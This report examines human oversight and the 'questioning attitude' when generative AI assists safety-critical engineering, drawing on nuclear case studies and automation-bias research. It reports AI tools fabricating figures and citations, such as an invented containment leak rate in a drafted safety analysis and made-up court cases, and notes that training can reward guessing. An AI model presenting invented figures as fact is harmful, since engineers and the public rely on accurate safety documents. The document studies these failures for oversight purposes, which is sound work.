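# Human oversight and a questioning attitude when generative AI assists safety-critical engineering

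## What is a questioning attitude, and why does generative AI test it?

In a safety-critical industry, an engineering mistake can kill people or do lasting harm to the environment. These industries include nuclear power, aviation, rail, oil and gas, chemical processing, and much of the work on vehicles and large structures. Their engineers spend a good part of the week searching old maintenance records, writing calculations, and drafting safety cases, which are structured arguments that a plant or vehicle is safe enough to operate. Many now give some of this work to generative AI, software that produces new text, code, images or designs in response to a request. Most of these tools are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

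Human oversight of generative AI means that a competent person examines its output, can reject it, and is responsible for the engineering that follows. After approving forty sound drafts, that person may receive one with the wrong design pressure. Whether they read that draft properly depends largely on what the nuclear industry calls a questioning attitude, the habit of challenging assumptions, conditions and answers before acting on them, even when nothing looks wrong.

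### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "questioning attitude" came out of the response to the Chernobyl accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the accident. Two years later, the group wrote that such a culture allows "an inherently questioning attitude". In IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), it expressed that attitude as eleven questions for anyone about to start a safety-related task. Some concern whether the person understands the task, has the knowledge to proceed, and faces any unusual circumstances. Others concern what can go wrong, what the consequences would be, and what to do if a fault occurs.

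The group accepted that trained people run through these questions almost automatically in routine work, but expected them to think more slowly when a task is new. It also held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. A reviewer who ticks a box under an AI-generated draft may have followed the procedure exactly without considering any of these questions.

American nuclear operators took up the idea after an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Inspections in 2002 found serious degradation of the reactor vessel head, and investigators counted weak safety culture among the root causes, according to *Safety Culture Common Language*, a 2014 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own standards body, responded in 2004 with eight principles. The sixth is that "a questioning attitude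 is cultivated", according to an NRC comparison of its terms with INPO's.

Two definitions are now in general use. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) lists a questioning attitude among nine traits of a positive safety culture. It defines the trait as people avoiding complacency and continually challenging existing conditions and activities to find discrepancies that might lead to error or inappropriate action. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) keeps almost the same wording but adds assumptions and anomalies to what people should challenge. The addition is useful for AI-assisted work because a draft can describe every existing condition correctly and still rest on an assumption that nobody chose.

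An NRC summary of incidents at power plants, fuel facilities and medical and industrial sites lists the lack of a questioning attitude among the causes, along with production pressure and poor communication. The policy's official text in the Federal Register (2011) describes security officers who slept in a "ready room" while on shift at a nuclear plant, and it also lists a missing questioning attitude among the weaknesses. Investigators made these findings after something had gone wrong. The findings are good evidence that the attitude was missing, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevents.

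### The four attributes in ordinary work

INPO divides the trait into four attributes. The task in the right-hand column, replacing a cooling-water pump, is invented, but the conduct largely follows the NRC's workplace examples.

| Attribute | Meaning | Replacing a cooling-water pump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear is recognized as special and unique | Complex technologies can fail in unpredictable ways | The engineer asks what other safety equipment shares the pump's power supply, and what a single fault could disable |
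| Challenge the unknown | Stop when conditions are uncertain, and deal with the risk before going on | The test run gives less flow than the calculation predicted. The engineer stops and investigates instead of blaming the flow meter |
| Challenge assumptions | Offer an opposing view when something seems incorrect | The old calculation takes 25 °C as the highest river temperature. The engineer asks where that figure came from and whether recent summers have passed it |
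| Avoid complacency | Plan for mistakes and hidden faults while expecting success | The team has fitted nine identical pumps without trouble. The engineer still checks the prerequisites and the work site before the tenth |

Only the second row starts from a warning sign, the low flow that makes the engineer stop. No warning sign prompts the question about river temperature or the site check before the tenth pump. Generative AI strains the habit of questioning most in cases like these, because its wrong answers are usually written in the same tidy prose as its right ones.

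Under INPO's separate trait on decision-making, people must determine that an action is safe before they proceed, rather than unsafe before they stop. By that rule, a reviewer who has found no error in an AI draft does not yet have a reason to accept it.

Other industries have similar ideas. Airlines train crews in crew resource management, which among other things teaches junior pilots to challenge a captain. Process-safety specialists speak of "chronic unease", a constant suspicion that a plant that is running quietly may have a hidden problem. Rolina (2018), in *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture*, applies the advisory group's wider concept to the railways, including its point that safety culture is "attitudinal as well as structural". An attitude needs structure to support it, and the nuclear industry provides some through checking routines.

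### Self-checking, peer checking and independent verification

Self-checking is the simplest of these routines. At a critical point, the person pauses, confirms that this is the right action on the right item, acts, and confirms the result. This helps people manage their attention, but it may add little or nothing in some work that doesn't involve handling equipment. For example, an engineer reading a forty-page draft has no single moment to pause and check, as they would before opening a valve.

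Peer checking adds a second person at the same time and place. The practitioner's article *Human Performance Tool Spotlight* explains that both people self-check in parallel and agree on the action before the performer takes it. The peer sees the action afresh because they are not yet absorbed in the task. Their check supplements the performer's own.

In independent verification, a qualified person or method checks the work without relying on it. Suppose an LLM summarises twenty years of inspection reports and an engineer uses the summary to calculate a pipe's remaining life. A colleague who repeats the calculation from the same summary has verified only the arithmetic. If the summary left out a thin spot found in 2011, both engineers will miss it. To verify the result independently, the colleague would need to go back to the inspection reports.

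Engineers need versions of these tools that suit desk work. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run US Department of Energy sites, points to a separate INPO guide for engineers and other "knowledge workers", with methods to anticipate, prevent and catch most of their errors. Knowing how AI generates its output helps engineers adapt such methods to it.

### How a language model produces an answer

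An LLM is a very large mathematical function. Developers adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, by training it on text. It answers a question in five steps.

1. The software gathers the user's question, the supplier's or employer's standing instructions and any attached documents into one long text.
2. It cuts that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers.
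3. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
4. The software selects one token, often with some deliberate randomness so that the most probable candidate does not always win.
5. It adds the token to the text and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answer is complete.

The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated from everything before it:

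P(answer | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × P(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) × …

No term in this expression represents whether a statement is true. True statements often score well because the training text contained many of them, and further training on human and automatic feedback pushes the model towards correct answers. Many current tools also write out long intermediate reasoning, run calculations in separate software, or search the web before replying. All of this can reduce errors, but the same loop still produces the sentences the engineer reads.

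Fabrication, which most people call hallucination, is when a model presents a false statement, figure or reference as fact. The boiling point of water appears many times in training text, but the design pressure of one line at one plant may not appear at all. When an engineer asks for that pressure, the model can still assign high probability to a number that looks right for such a line, with the right units and perhaps a clause number from a real standard. Training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", but it encourages guessing if the scoring gives credit for a lucky guess and none for a blank answer.

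Engineers have no single figure they can use for how often current models hallucinate, because the rate depends on the model, the question, the documents supplied and how rare the fact is. A rate from general-knowledge tests therefore transfers poorly to a plant's own valve list. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 human-factors papers for Idaho National Laboratory, with LLM aids for nuclear plants in mind. It names hallucination as a key challenge but gives no rate for it. *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) sensibly recommends that an organisation monitor its own use to learn what kinds of error occur and how often.

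### What retrieval from documents cures

Retrieval-augmented generation is the common remedy. The tool searches a chosen collection, such as a plant's procedures and condition reports, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's prompt along with the question. The model then answers from those passages, usually with citations.

With retrieval, the model no longer has to supply a plant-specific figure from training text that never contained it, and the citation gives the engineer somewhere to look. Yamani and colleagues describe retrieval as a way of "crosschecking" the model's answer against an external knowledge base, but that overstates what it usually does. The model usually receives the passages before it writes, so they serve as evidence for the answer, but the finished answer is not independently verified against them unless someone adds that step.

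Answers drawn from retrieved documents can still be wrong in several ways. The search may return a superseded revision, or miss the one relevant report because its author used a different name for the component. The model may drop a "not", merge two passages about different pumps, or cite a page that does not support the sentence. If the record itself is wrong, the answer will be wrong even if it cites the record correctly. Yamani and colleagues add that too much retrieved material can bury the important message. They also suggest that such tools could display a confidence level for each output, though experiments are still under way on how to show it so that operators read it correctly.

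A missed document is the worst of these for a reviewer. A reviewer can catch a false citation by opening the cited page, but nothing in the answer shows that the search missed a report.

### An LLM beside a validated engineering code

Engineers already rely on software whose inner workings few of them could reproduce by hand, so they may fairly ask why an LLM should need special treatment. LLMs are usually compared with validated engineering codes. These are programs that calculate quantities such as coolant temperatures or stresses in a bridge, and their developers have checked the results against experiments over a stated range.

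| | Validated engineering code | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same version and input give the same result, apart from small numerical differences between machines | The same question can bring different answers, through random selection, a small change of wording or a supplier's update |
| Known range of validity | The documentation states the pressures, geometries or materials that the tests covered | No comparable boundary exists. Success on one task is weak evidence about a similar one |
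| Visible assumptions | A reviewer can inspect the equations, input file and material data | The learned numbers cannot be read as assumptions. An explanation from the model is more generated text and may not match how the answer arose |
| Typical errors | Wrong input, too coarse a model, use outside the tested range. The error recurs when someone repeats the run | A false figure, clause or reference inside otherwise sound text, which may vanish on the next run |

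Even a validated code may print a neat but worthless number without warning when it is used outside its tested range, but a reviewer can look that range up. Alexander describes a "jagged frontier" between what generative AI does well and what it does badly, which people find very hard to map. Fixing the model version and turning off the randomness will improve the first row of the table but not the other three.

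### What happens to the habit of checking

Alexander, a lecturer at the University of York, has a further worry that would remain even if LLMs were accurate. Hazard and accident analyses produce documents, but in his view their value lies in what engineers learn about the system while doing them, and nobody can judge from the document alone how well they learned it. If he is right, a team could receive a flawless hazard list from an LLM and understand its plant less well than a team that struggled to write a mediocre one. He bases this argument on experience in the field, not on an experiment. It closely fits the IAEA's first question, since someone who starts with a finished draft can easily skip asking whether they understand the task.

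Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, give a related warning about everyday use. Researchers and practitioners increasingly use generative AI to analyse data and write or summarise technical reports, in ways that few organisations document, and this may affect rigour and attention to detail. The paper does not measure this effect.

Research on older forms of automation, much of it from aviation, provides two terms for what can go wrong. Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. For example, an engineer might accept the tool's figure for pipe thickness even though a recent inspection sheet on the desk gives a lower one. Automation complacency means monitoring a tool less closely because it has usually worked, as when someone opens every citation in the first month and hardly any by the sixth.

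The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a summary leaves out a cracked weld and nobody looks for one. In a commission error, a person follows the tool's wrong advice, for example by entering a fabricated torque value in a work order. A later checker can find the wrong value on the page, but to catch an omission, someone has to go back to the records and look for problems the draft doesn't mention.

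## Where do safety-critical industries use generative AI today?

The harm an omission or a false figure can do depends on what the engineer uses the tool for. A poor search may waste an hour, or it may miss an important report. A wrong diagnosis can send a maintenance crew to the wrong pump. The table lists the main uses, from those that affect safety decisions least directly to those that affect them most directly.

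| Use | What the tool produces | How an error could reach a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Passages, citations and a short answer | The engineer decides without a record that the search missed |
| Sorting reports | A category or priority for each report | A serious leak lands in the low-priority pile and waits |
| Drafting | Text for a procedure, safety analysis or licence application | A wrong limit enters the approved document and later work copies it |
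| Analysis and code | Calculations, input files or software | A wrong input gives a believable result |
| Recommendation | A diagnosis or a proposed action | Someone carries it out |

Most of the examples below come from American nuclear power. According to iXBT's *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, AI became available for work at nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors during 2026, and most have begun to use it. AI appeals to plants partly because they must document their compliance and every incident for the regulator, and partly because they are losing experienced staff. That loss also leaves fewer people who can tell when a tool is wrong.

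### Searching records

The start-up Atomic Canyon announced the installation of its search tool at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California in November 2024. The company presented it as the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), Maureen Zawalick of the plant's owner, PG&E, estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, and expected the tool to bring that time "way down". She likened the tool to a "copilot" and said it would not be a "decision-maker".

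The same company built the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which became available to plants across the US fleet on 18 August 2026. INPO, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute helped to develop and validate it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. Plants tried it for six months before the launch. Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early users.

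NIVA has two assistants so far. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and the other searches for past events at other plants by meaning as well as keyword. Both cite their sources. Atomic Canyon trained the retrieval models behind NIVA on more than 53 million pages from the NRC, so the models recognise nuclear terms and acronyms that a general search engine might miss. That training helps the tool find the right record, but it doesn't ensure that the written answer reports the record correctly.

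There is little public evidence about the AI's accuracy. Nuclear Engineering International reported that field testing at Diablo Canyon "proved" the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations, but did not give the number of questions asked or errors found. Robert Austin of EPRI was more careful when he presented the pilot to an NRC symposium in March, labelling every screenshot "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT" (Austin, 2026, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*).

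NIVA is not allowed to make decisions about running a reactor. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, says that risk and regulation will keep people in charge of those decisions for the foreseeable future. Engineers still need to check NIVA's answers, because what a search returns or misses can lead them to a poor decision.

Reactor designers use similar tools. NuScale Power (2026), which develops small reactors, announced in August that it was deploying an AI platform to find engineering methods, standards and licensing evidence. It said that a proof of concept could cut the time to find relevant information "by as much as 80%". This figure measures only speed, so a search could achieve it while missing one of five relevant reports.

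### Sorting condition reports

Nuclear plants record problems in condition reports, which cover anything from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reviewing and sorting these reports, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. The article describes MIRACLE, an Idaho National Laboratory (INL) tool for this work. MIRACLE uses an older generation of machine learning, and sorting text into categories does not require a model that can write. Newer products add language models that can summarise a report or find similar ones.

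Nuclearn, an American company whose products include software for screening condition reports, claimed in September 2025 that more than 65 reactors worldwide were using its tools (De Chant, 2025, *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*). A year later, iXBT's summary said Nuclearn was working with more than 65 American companies, including NuScale. The US has only 94 operating reactors, many of them owned by the same few companies, so one of these accounts may have confused reactors with customers. Neither figure measures how often the software categorizes reports correctly.

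That error rate matters because if staff read only the reports that the software marks as important, they will miss a leak that it wrongly marked as low priority. To find such mistakes, the plant has to read some of the low-priority reports too.

### Drafting safety documents

In spring 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced that an AI tool had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, work that it said typically takes a team four to six weeks. The tool was Gordian, from the start-up Everstar, and the NRC, Microsoft and two national laboratories also took part in the trial. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the trial was a proof of concept that generated only chapter 5 of an application, although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* described the result as a "license application".

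Gordian converted an existing preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the form that the NRC expects. It also listed information that a full application would still need, as ExecutiveGov reported. An expert then reviewed the document and judged its quality favorably, according to NAM's *AI Successfully Accelerates Nuclear License Application Process*. The one day covers only the time the tool took to generate the text, so a fair comparison with four to six weeks would add the hours that people spent preparing the input and checking 208 pages of output.

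A more detailed INL study, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), shows what such checking can find. The researchers used a pre-release Microsoft tool to generate the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real test building. They ran the tool with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, because their government cloud did not yet allow anything much newer. They gave it an outline, a prompt for each section and a library of design documents. Separate AI agents then searched the library, wrote the text and reviewed it.

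Anyone who reviews such drafts should know about one error. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a stated pressure, but the tool wrote 10,500. The unit and the test pressure were correct, and the sentence read like any other in a safety analysis.

Nuclear safety analysts found other problems when they read the full chapter. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other kinds of reactor. It gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, although the test building can host no more than 20. Some passages contained leftover instructions and conversations between the AI agents. A reviewer will spot those at once, but can find the wrong leak rate only by checking the design document.

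The team also gave one section of the chapter to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both reported the leak rate correctly and scored five out of five for factual correctness, compared with two for the Microsoft tool. However, GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A draft can therefore score full marks for factual correctness and still omit something a safety analyst would look for first. Claude scored five on every measure, but one section is too little to predict how it would do on a whole safety analysis.

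Search settings also changed the drafts. With a low relevance threshold, the Microsoft tool added features that many nuclear plants have but that the source documents did not clearly support. With the strictest threshold, it stayed closer to the sources but left out the wind and snow loads. A reviewer cannot tell from the finished text which setting produced it.

The analysts estimated that the draft could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Nobody timed the two methods side by side, and there was no similar chapter in the new format to compare against. Later in their report, Sinha Roy and colleagues still call the saving "demonstrated" and plan to use the tool on an active project, a test bed called LOTUS. An informed guess by experienced analysts has some value, but the report should describe it as a guess.

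Other industries are exploring the same use. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tested how well LLMs could write safety cases for an automated-driving system. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects, in its roadmap for AI safety assurance, that certification documents can "also be auto generated". Neither source shows how many carmakers, airlines, railways or refineries already draft safety documents this way, since one is an academic test and the other a regulator's expectation.

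### Analysis and code

Some companies want AI to check engineering work as well as write about it. TerraPower is building the Natrium reactor in Wyoming, and its founder, Bill Gates, told visitors during an October site tour, "We're using AI itself to check our plans, check our designs." He also mentioned permits and other paperwork, according to Cowboy State Daily. His remarks don't show which designs the AI checks, whether engineers had already checked them, or what it has found, so it is unclear whether the AI is an extra check or a replacement for one.

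The same article describes a narrower project at the University of Wyoming and INL, with a DOE grant of $906,382. The researchers plan to use an LLM to coordinate established programs that predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. The LLM will move data between the programs and catch common errors, while the programs do the physics calculations. Engineers can validate the software that does these calculations, but the LLM could still pass the wrong temperature from one program to the next. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, says that her group tests its AI tools on calculations whose answers it already knows.

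Results are weaker when the model does the safety analysis alone. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to assess risks using two established methods that trace how accidents can arise from interactions between parts of a system. Both models showed weaknesses, although ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the prompt better. Newer models may well do better, but the study is still a reason to test a model on the chosen method before relying on its hazard list.

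### Recommending an action

NIVA's third assistant is meant to go further than the first two by suggesting possible causes of equipment failure and leading engineers through a diagnosis step by step. Atomic Canyon plans a restricted pilot later in 2026. Each suggestion will carry a citation so that engineers can check it against plant records before they act. A citation can show that a manual recommends a certain test for a certain fault, but not that a particular pump has that fault.

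NASA has used generative AI to plan a drive for the Perseverance rover on Mars, with no crew at risk. Its Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked on the plan with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The rover carried out the drive on 8 and 10 December 2025, according to TechTarget. For its software projects, NASA recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls.

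People in the nuclear sector disagree about how much more AI should do. The Markup reported that Lauderdale told CalMatters there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". At an IAEA symposium in December 2025, a DOE scientist described a much larger role for AI, which 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* interpreted as a belief that AI can replace people in power plants. No deployment described here gives a language model the authority to run a plant.

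### Should AI draft a safety case?

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf sharply criticize AI drafting in a report that the AI Now Institute published in November 2025. They object to the idea that licensing is slow because it involves a lot of writing. They argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and can control them. Engineers write the documents to reason about safety, compare designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. If a tool supplies the text, the company may get its document without doing that reasoning. Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that a very small mistake in licensing can lead to a catastrophic one later.

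Like Alexander's worry about hazard analysis, this objection would hold even if the model made no mistakes. But it is based on the purpose of licensing, not on evidence of how much understanding engineers lose when they edit a draft instead of writing one. They might lose very little on a site description and a great deal on an accident analysis.

NASA researchers found little evidence on how well LLMs work with assurance arguments, the structured reasoning central to a safety case. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on the subject. Some proposed that LLMs write the arguments. Others proposed that LLMs look for "defeaters", facts or objections that would undermine an argument, or translate arguments into formal logic. Only eight of the 14 described any test of whether the idea works.

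The tests had serious limits. Four works quizzed the models on the notation engineers use for safety arguments, but the answers are in manuals available online. Six compared a model's output with something people had written earlier. In one of these, an LLM looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and the paper reports that the model "completely identified more than half" of them. Graydon and Lehman point out that the published examples were older than the models, so a model may have seen the answers in training. The examples were also small and academic, far simpler than the evidence an aircraft needs for certification. They conclude that nobody has shown an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any domain.

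They give an example of how such text can go wrong. A Google search about safety cases for "PES", which in this field presumably means programmable electronic systems, returned an AI overview that treated the abbreviation as personal protective equipment. The overview described claims and evidence quite sensibly, but ended by discussing masks and gloves.

Developers reply that the model needs tighter limits. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, responds to the NASA work by arguing that LLMs can draft safety evidence if users restrict them to verifiable sources. DOE similarly says that engineering and physics models ensure that Gordian's outputs are "computed and verified rather than inferred". Tools that work as described should invent fewer figures, but neither reply addresses the worry that engineers will understand the plant less well. Both claims also need independent tests,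 because they come from organisations that promote the tools.

Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), told Cowboy State Daily that AI drafts documents in a fraction of the usual time, which leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. He thinks the tool can get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there", with the expert then responsible for examining the result. If engineers spend the saved time on testing, they could end up understanding the plant better than before, but they could also spend it producing more documents. Harter's percentage is a personal estimate, and INL's own study did not measure how much time AI saved or how engineers used that time.

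In that study, Sinha Roy and colleagues report that the people who generated the chapter were not nuclear safety specialists, and they present this as part of the saving. Guerra and Khlaaf would see it as a large part of the problem, because the specialists first saw the safety case after it had been drafted. The DOE trial does even less to settle the question, because Gordian converted an existing analysis.

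Regulators have so far accepted the tools on condition that experts stay involved. Nicholas Buggs, an enterprise architect at the NRC, told a symposium in March 2026 that "we’re always validating, always looking at the outputs". He gave no data on how many errors this catches. The consultancy Adelard set a stricter test in a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that month, under which anyone who deploys AI must show that its benefits outweigh the risks it introduces. Adelard also wrote that people who are to own AI output in nuclear work need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves or with conventional tools. A company that uses AI to draft safety cases would therefore have to keep engineers who can still write one.

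Graydon and Lehman want experiments on people supervising an LLM, because supervising is a different task from writing and nobody yet knows how well people do it. They also question the usual comparison with an engineer who has no help. If a model is useful because it has learned common patterns of argument and common objections, an organisation could instead give its engineers those patterns and a checklist of objections, and let them do the writing.

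## Why do qualified people stop checking a tool that is usually right?

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who rely too much on an automated tool usually don't mean to. They open fewer of the source documents, or open them after the tool's output has shaped what they expect to find. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly in cockpits and hospitals, and have found that skilled people make these mistakes too. The participants were students, pilots and doctors, so the percentages from these studies cannot predict how many errors an engineer would miss in a safety analysis.

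Yamani and colleagues may provide some evidence from the nuclear field. Their earlier experiments on LLM output used university students as participants. In June 2025 they were extending the experiments to employees of Idaho National Laboratory but had no results to report yet. They said nobody had studied how the particular risks of running a nuclear plant affect people's trust in an LLM.

### Missing what the tool did not flag

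An automated aid changes where people look. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested this on 80 students who flew a simple computer simulation. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

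The session contained 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

Even so, the aid raised the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about eleven more right on ordinary events but about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. Anyone who looked only at the total would miss that the aid had introduced errors that people working alone hardly ever made.

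The students relied on the aid instead of the gauges even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. Afterwards they guessed that it had announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. If engineers behave in the same way, a warning that LLMs hallucinate will do little by itself. The comparison has limits, because the students also had a joystick to manage, which gave them a constant reason to look away from the gauges. An engineer at a desk has more freedom to look, but usually has other work waiting.

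Engineers can check an AI summary of documents against the original records. However, an engineer who receives a summary will probably open only the reports it mentions, which are the ones least likely to reveal an omission. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on automation bias in nuclear regulation, Stein (2026) warns that when a tool flags nothing, reviewers may come to treat that as evidence that no problem exists. The tool may be unable to detect that kind of problem.

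### Starting from the tool's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even when later evidence justifies moving further from it. Suppose an LLM lists twelve hazards for replacing a cooling-water pump. A conscientious reviewer may examine all twelve, correct two and reword another without asking whether any hazards are missing. An engineer starting from a blank page would have to ask that. Stein calls this effect hypothesis narrowing, in which people search less broadly once a system has framed the likely issue.

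*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a wrong suggestion can sway a medical expert. The study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

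Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, the tool would raise accuracy on average only if fewer than about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way.

The researchers also tested whether explanations would help. Half of the clinicians saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. With a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. That should have been a strong hint, but clinicians who saw the heatmaps still scored 9.1 points below their baseline. They did 2.3 points better than those who saw no heatmap, a difference that was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points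 better). A modest benefit is still possible, but the result gives good reason to doubt that an explanation will reliably expose a bad answer.

An LLM's written explanation might work better or worse than a heatmap. It might well be more persuasive, because the model can produce a sensible-looking argument for a wrong figure as easily as for a right one.

Jabbour and colleagues did not separate anchoring from deference. Some clinicians may have started from the model's answer and adjusted too little, while others may have assumed the model was more likely to be right. Studies in which people answer before they see the advice come closer to separating the two. Stein reports that across controlled studies of clinical decision aids, clinicians abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one in 6% to 11% of consultations. Committing to an answer first therefore does not fully protect people,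 but it does leave a record of what they thought before they saw the advice.

### Taking fluency and citations as proof

Good technical prose is a fair sign of a human writer's competence, because someone who uses the right units, cites the right standard and qualifies a claim in the right place has usually worked in the field. An LLM can do all of this whether or not the claim is true. Ibrahim and colleagues list confident tone, structured answers and citations among the features that lead people to mistake polish for reliability. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had made up. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so lack of skill cannot explain the failure.

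Training in AI may not be enough either. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

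About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the tool, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who received only sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed suggestions in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound suggestions, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

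GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters little because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that no group worked without AI, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. The researchers also did not compare polished wording with clumsy wording, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from fluency.

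Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations in a later experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a retrieval tool for dermatology and tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries. For each of 16 questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw the tool's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the tool's answer, and kept or changed their own.

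The tool raised accuracy substantially, from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians sometimes abandoned correct answers when the tool was wrong. They kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases in which they judged that no source supported the tool's wrong advice, but in only 8 of the 23 in which they judged that at least one source did.

These physicians had looked at the source, as most guidance asks reviewers to do. They also had good reason to give it weight, because the tool was right 93% of the time on questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 66% where they found none. A citation that seems to fit is real evidence, so people find it hard to discount when it misleads them. An engineer faces the same difficulty when a tool cites a genuine page that gives the correct limit for a different pump.

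The groups of 25 and 23 cases are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random, because the physicians themselves judged which ones were supportive. Physicians already half persuaded by the tool's answer may have read its sources more generously. If so, the citation was partly an excuse for changing an answer and not the cause. The researchers avoid calling the overall pattern automation bias. Physicians did not accept the tool's advice blindly, since they rejected wrong advice in about 65% of the cases where they had been right.

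### Why checking comes to feel like wasted time

Most experiments last an hour or two, but an engineer may use the same tool for years. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in one draft out of twenty and a thorough check takes half an hour. A reviewer who catches every error will find one every ten hours of checking, on average. If the supplier improves the tool to one serious error in a hundred drafts, finding one will take fifty hours.

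A more accurate tool also makes long runs without an error more likely. With the older tool, the chance that forty drafts in a row are sound is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With the better tool it is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Most reviewers of the better tool would approve their first forty drafts without meeting a serious error, and each sound draft would give them a reason to think the last check had been unnecessary. Researchers call this learned carelessness. Stein warns that a review aid that is 95% accurate may do the most damage once people have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

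Even a reviewer who isn't lazy can stop checking. Every check takes half an hour of the reviewer's time now, while an error is unlikely and may harm someone else years later. A manager who praises fast turnaround gives the reviewer another reason to skip the check.

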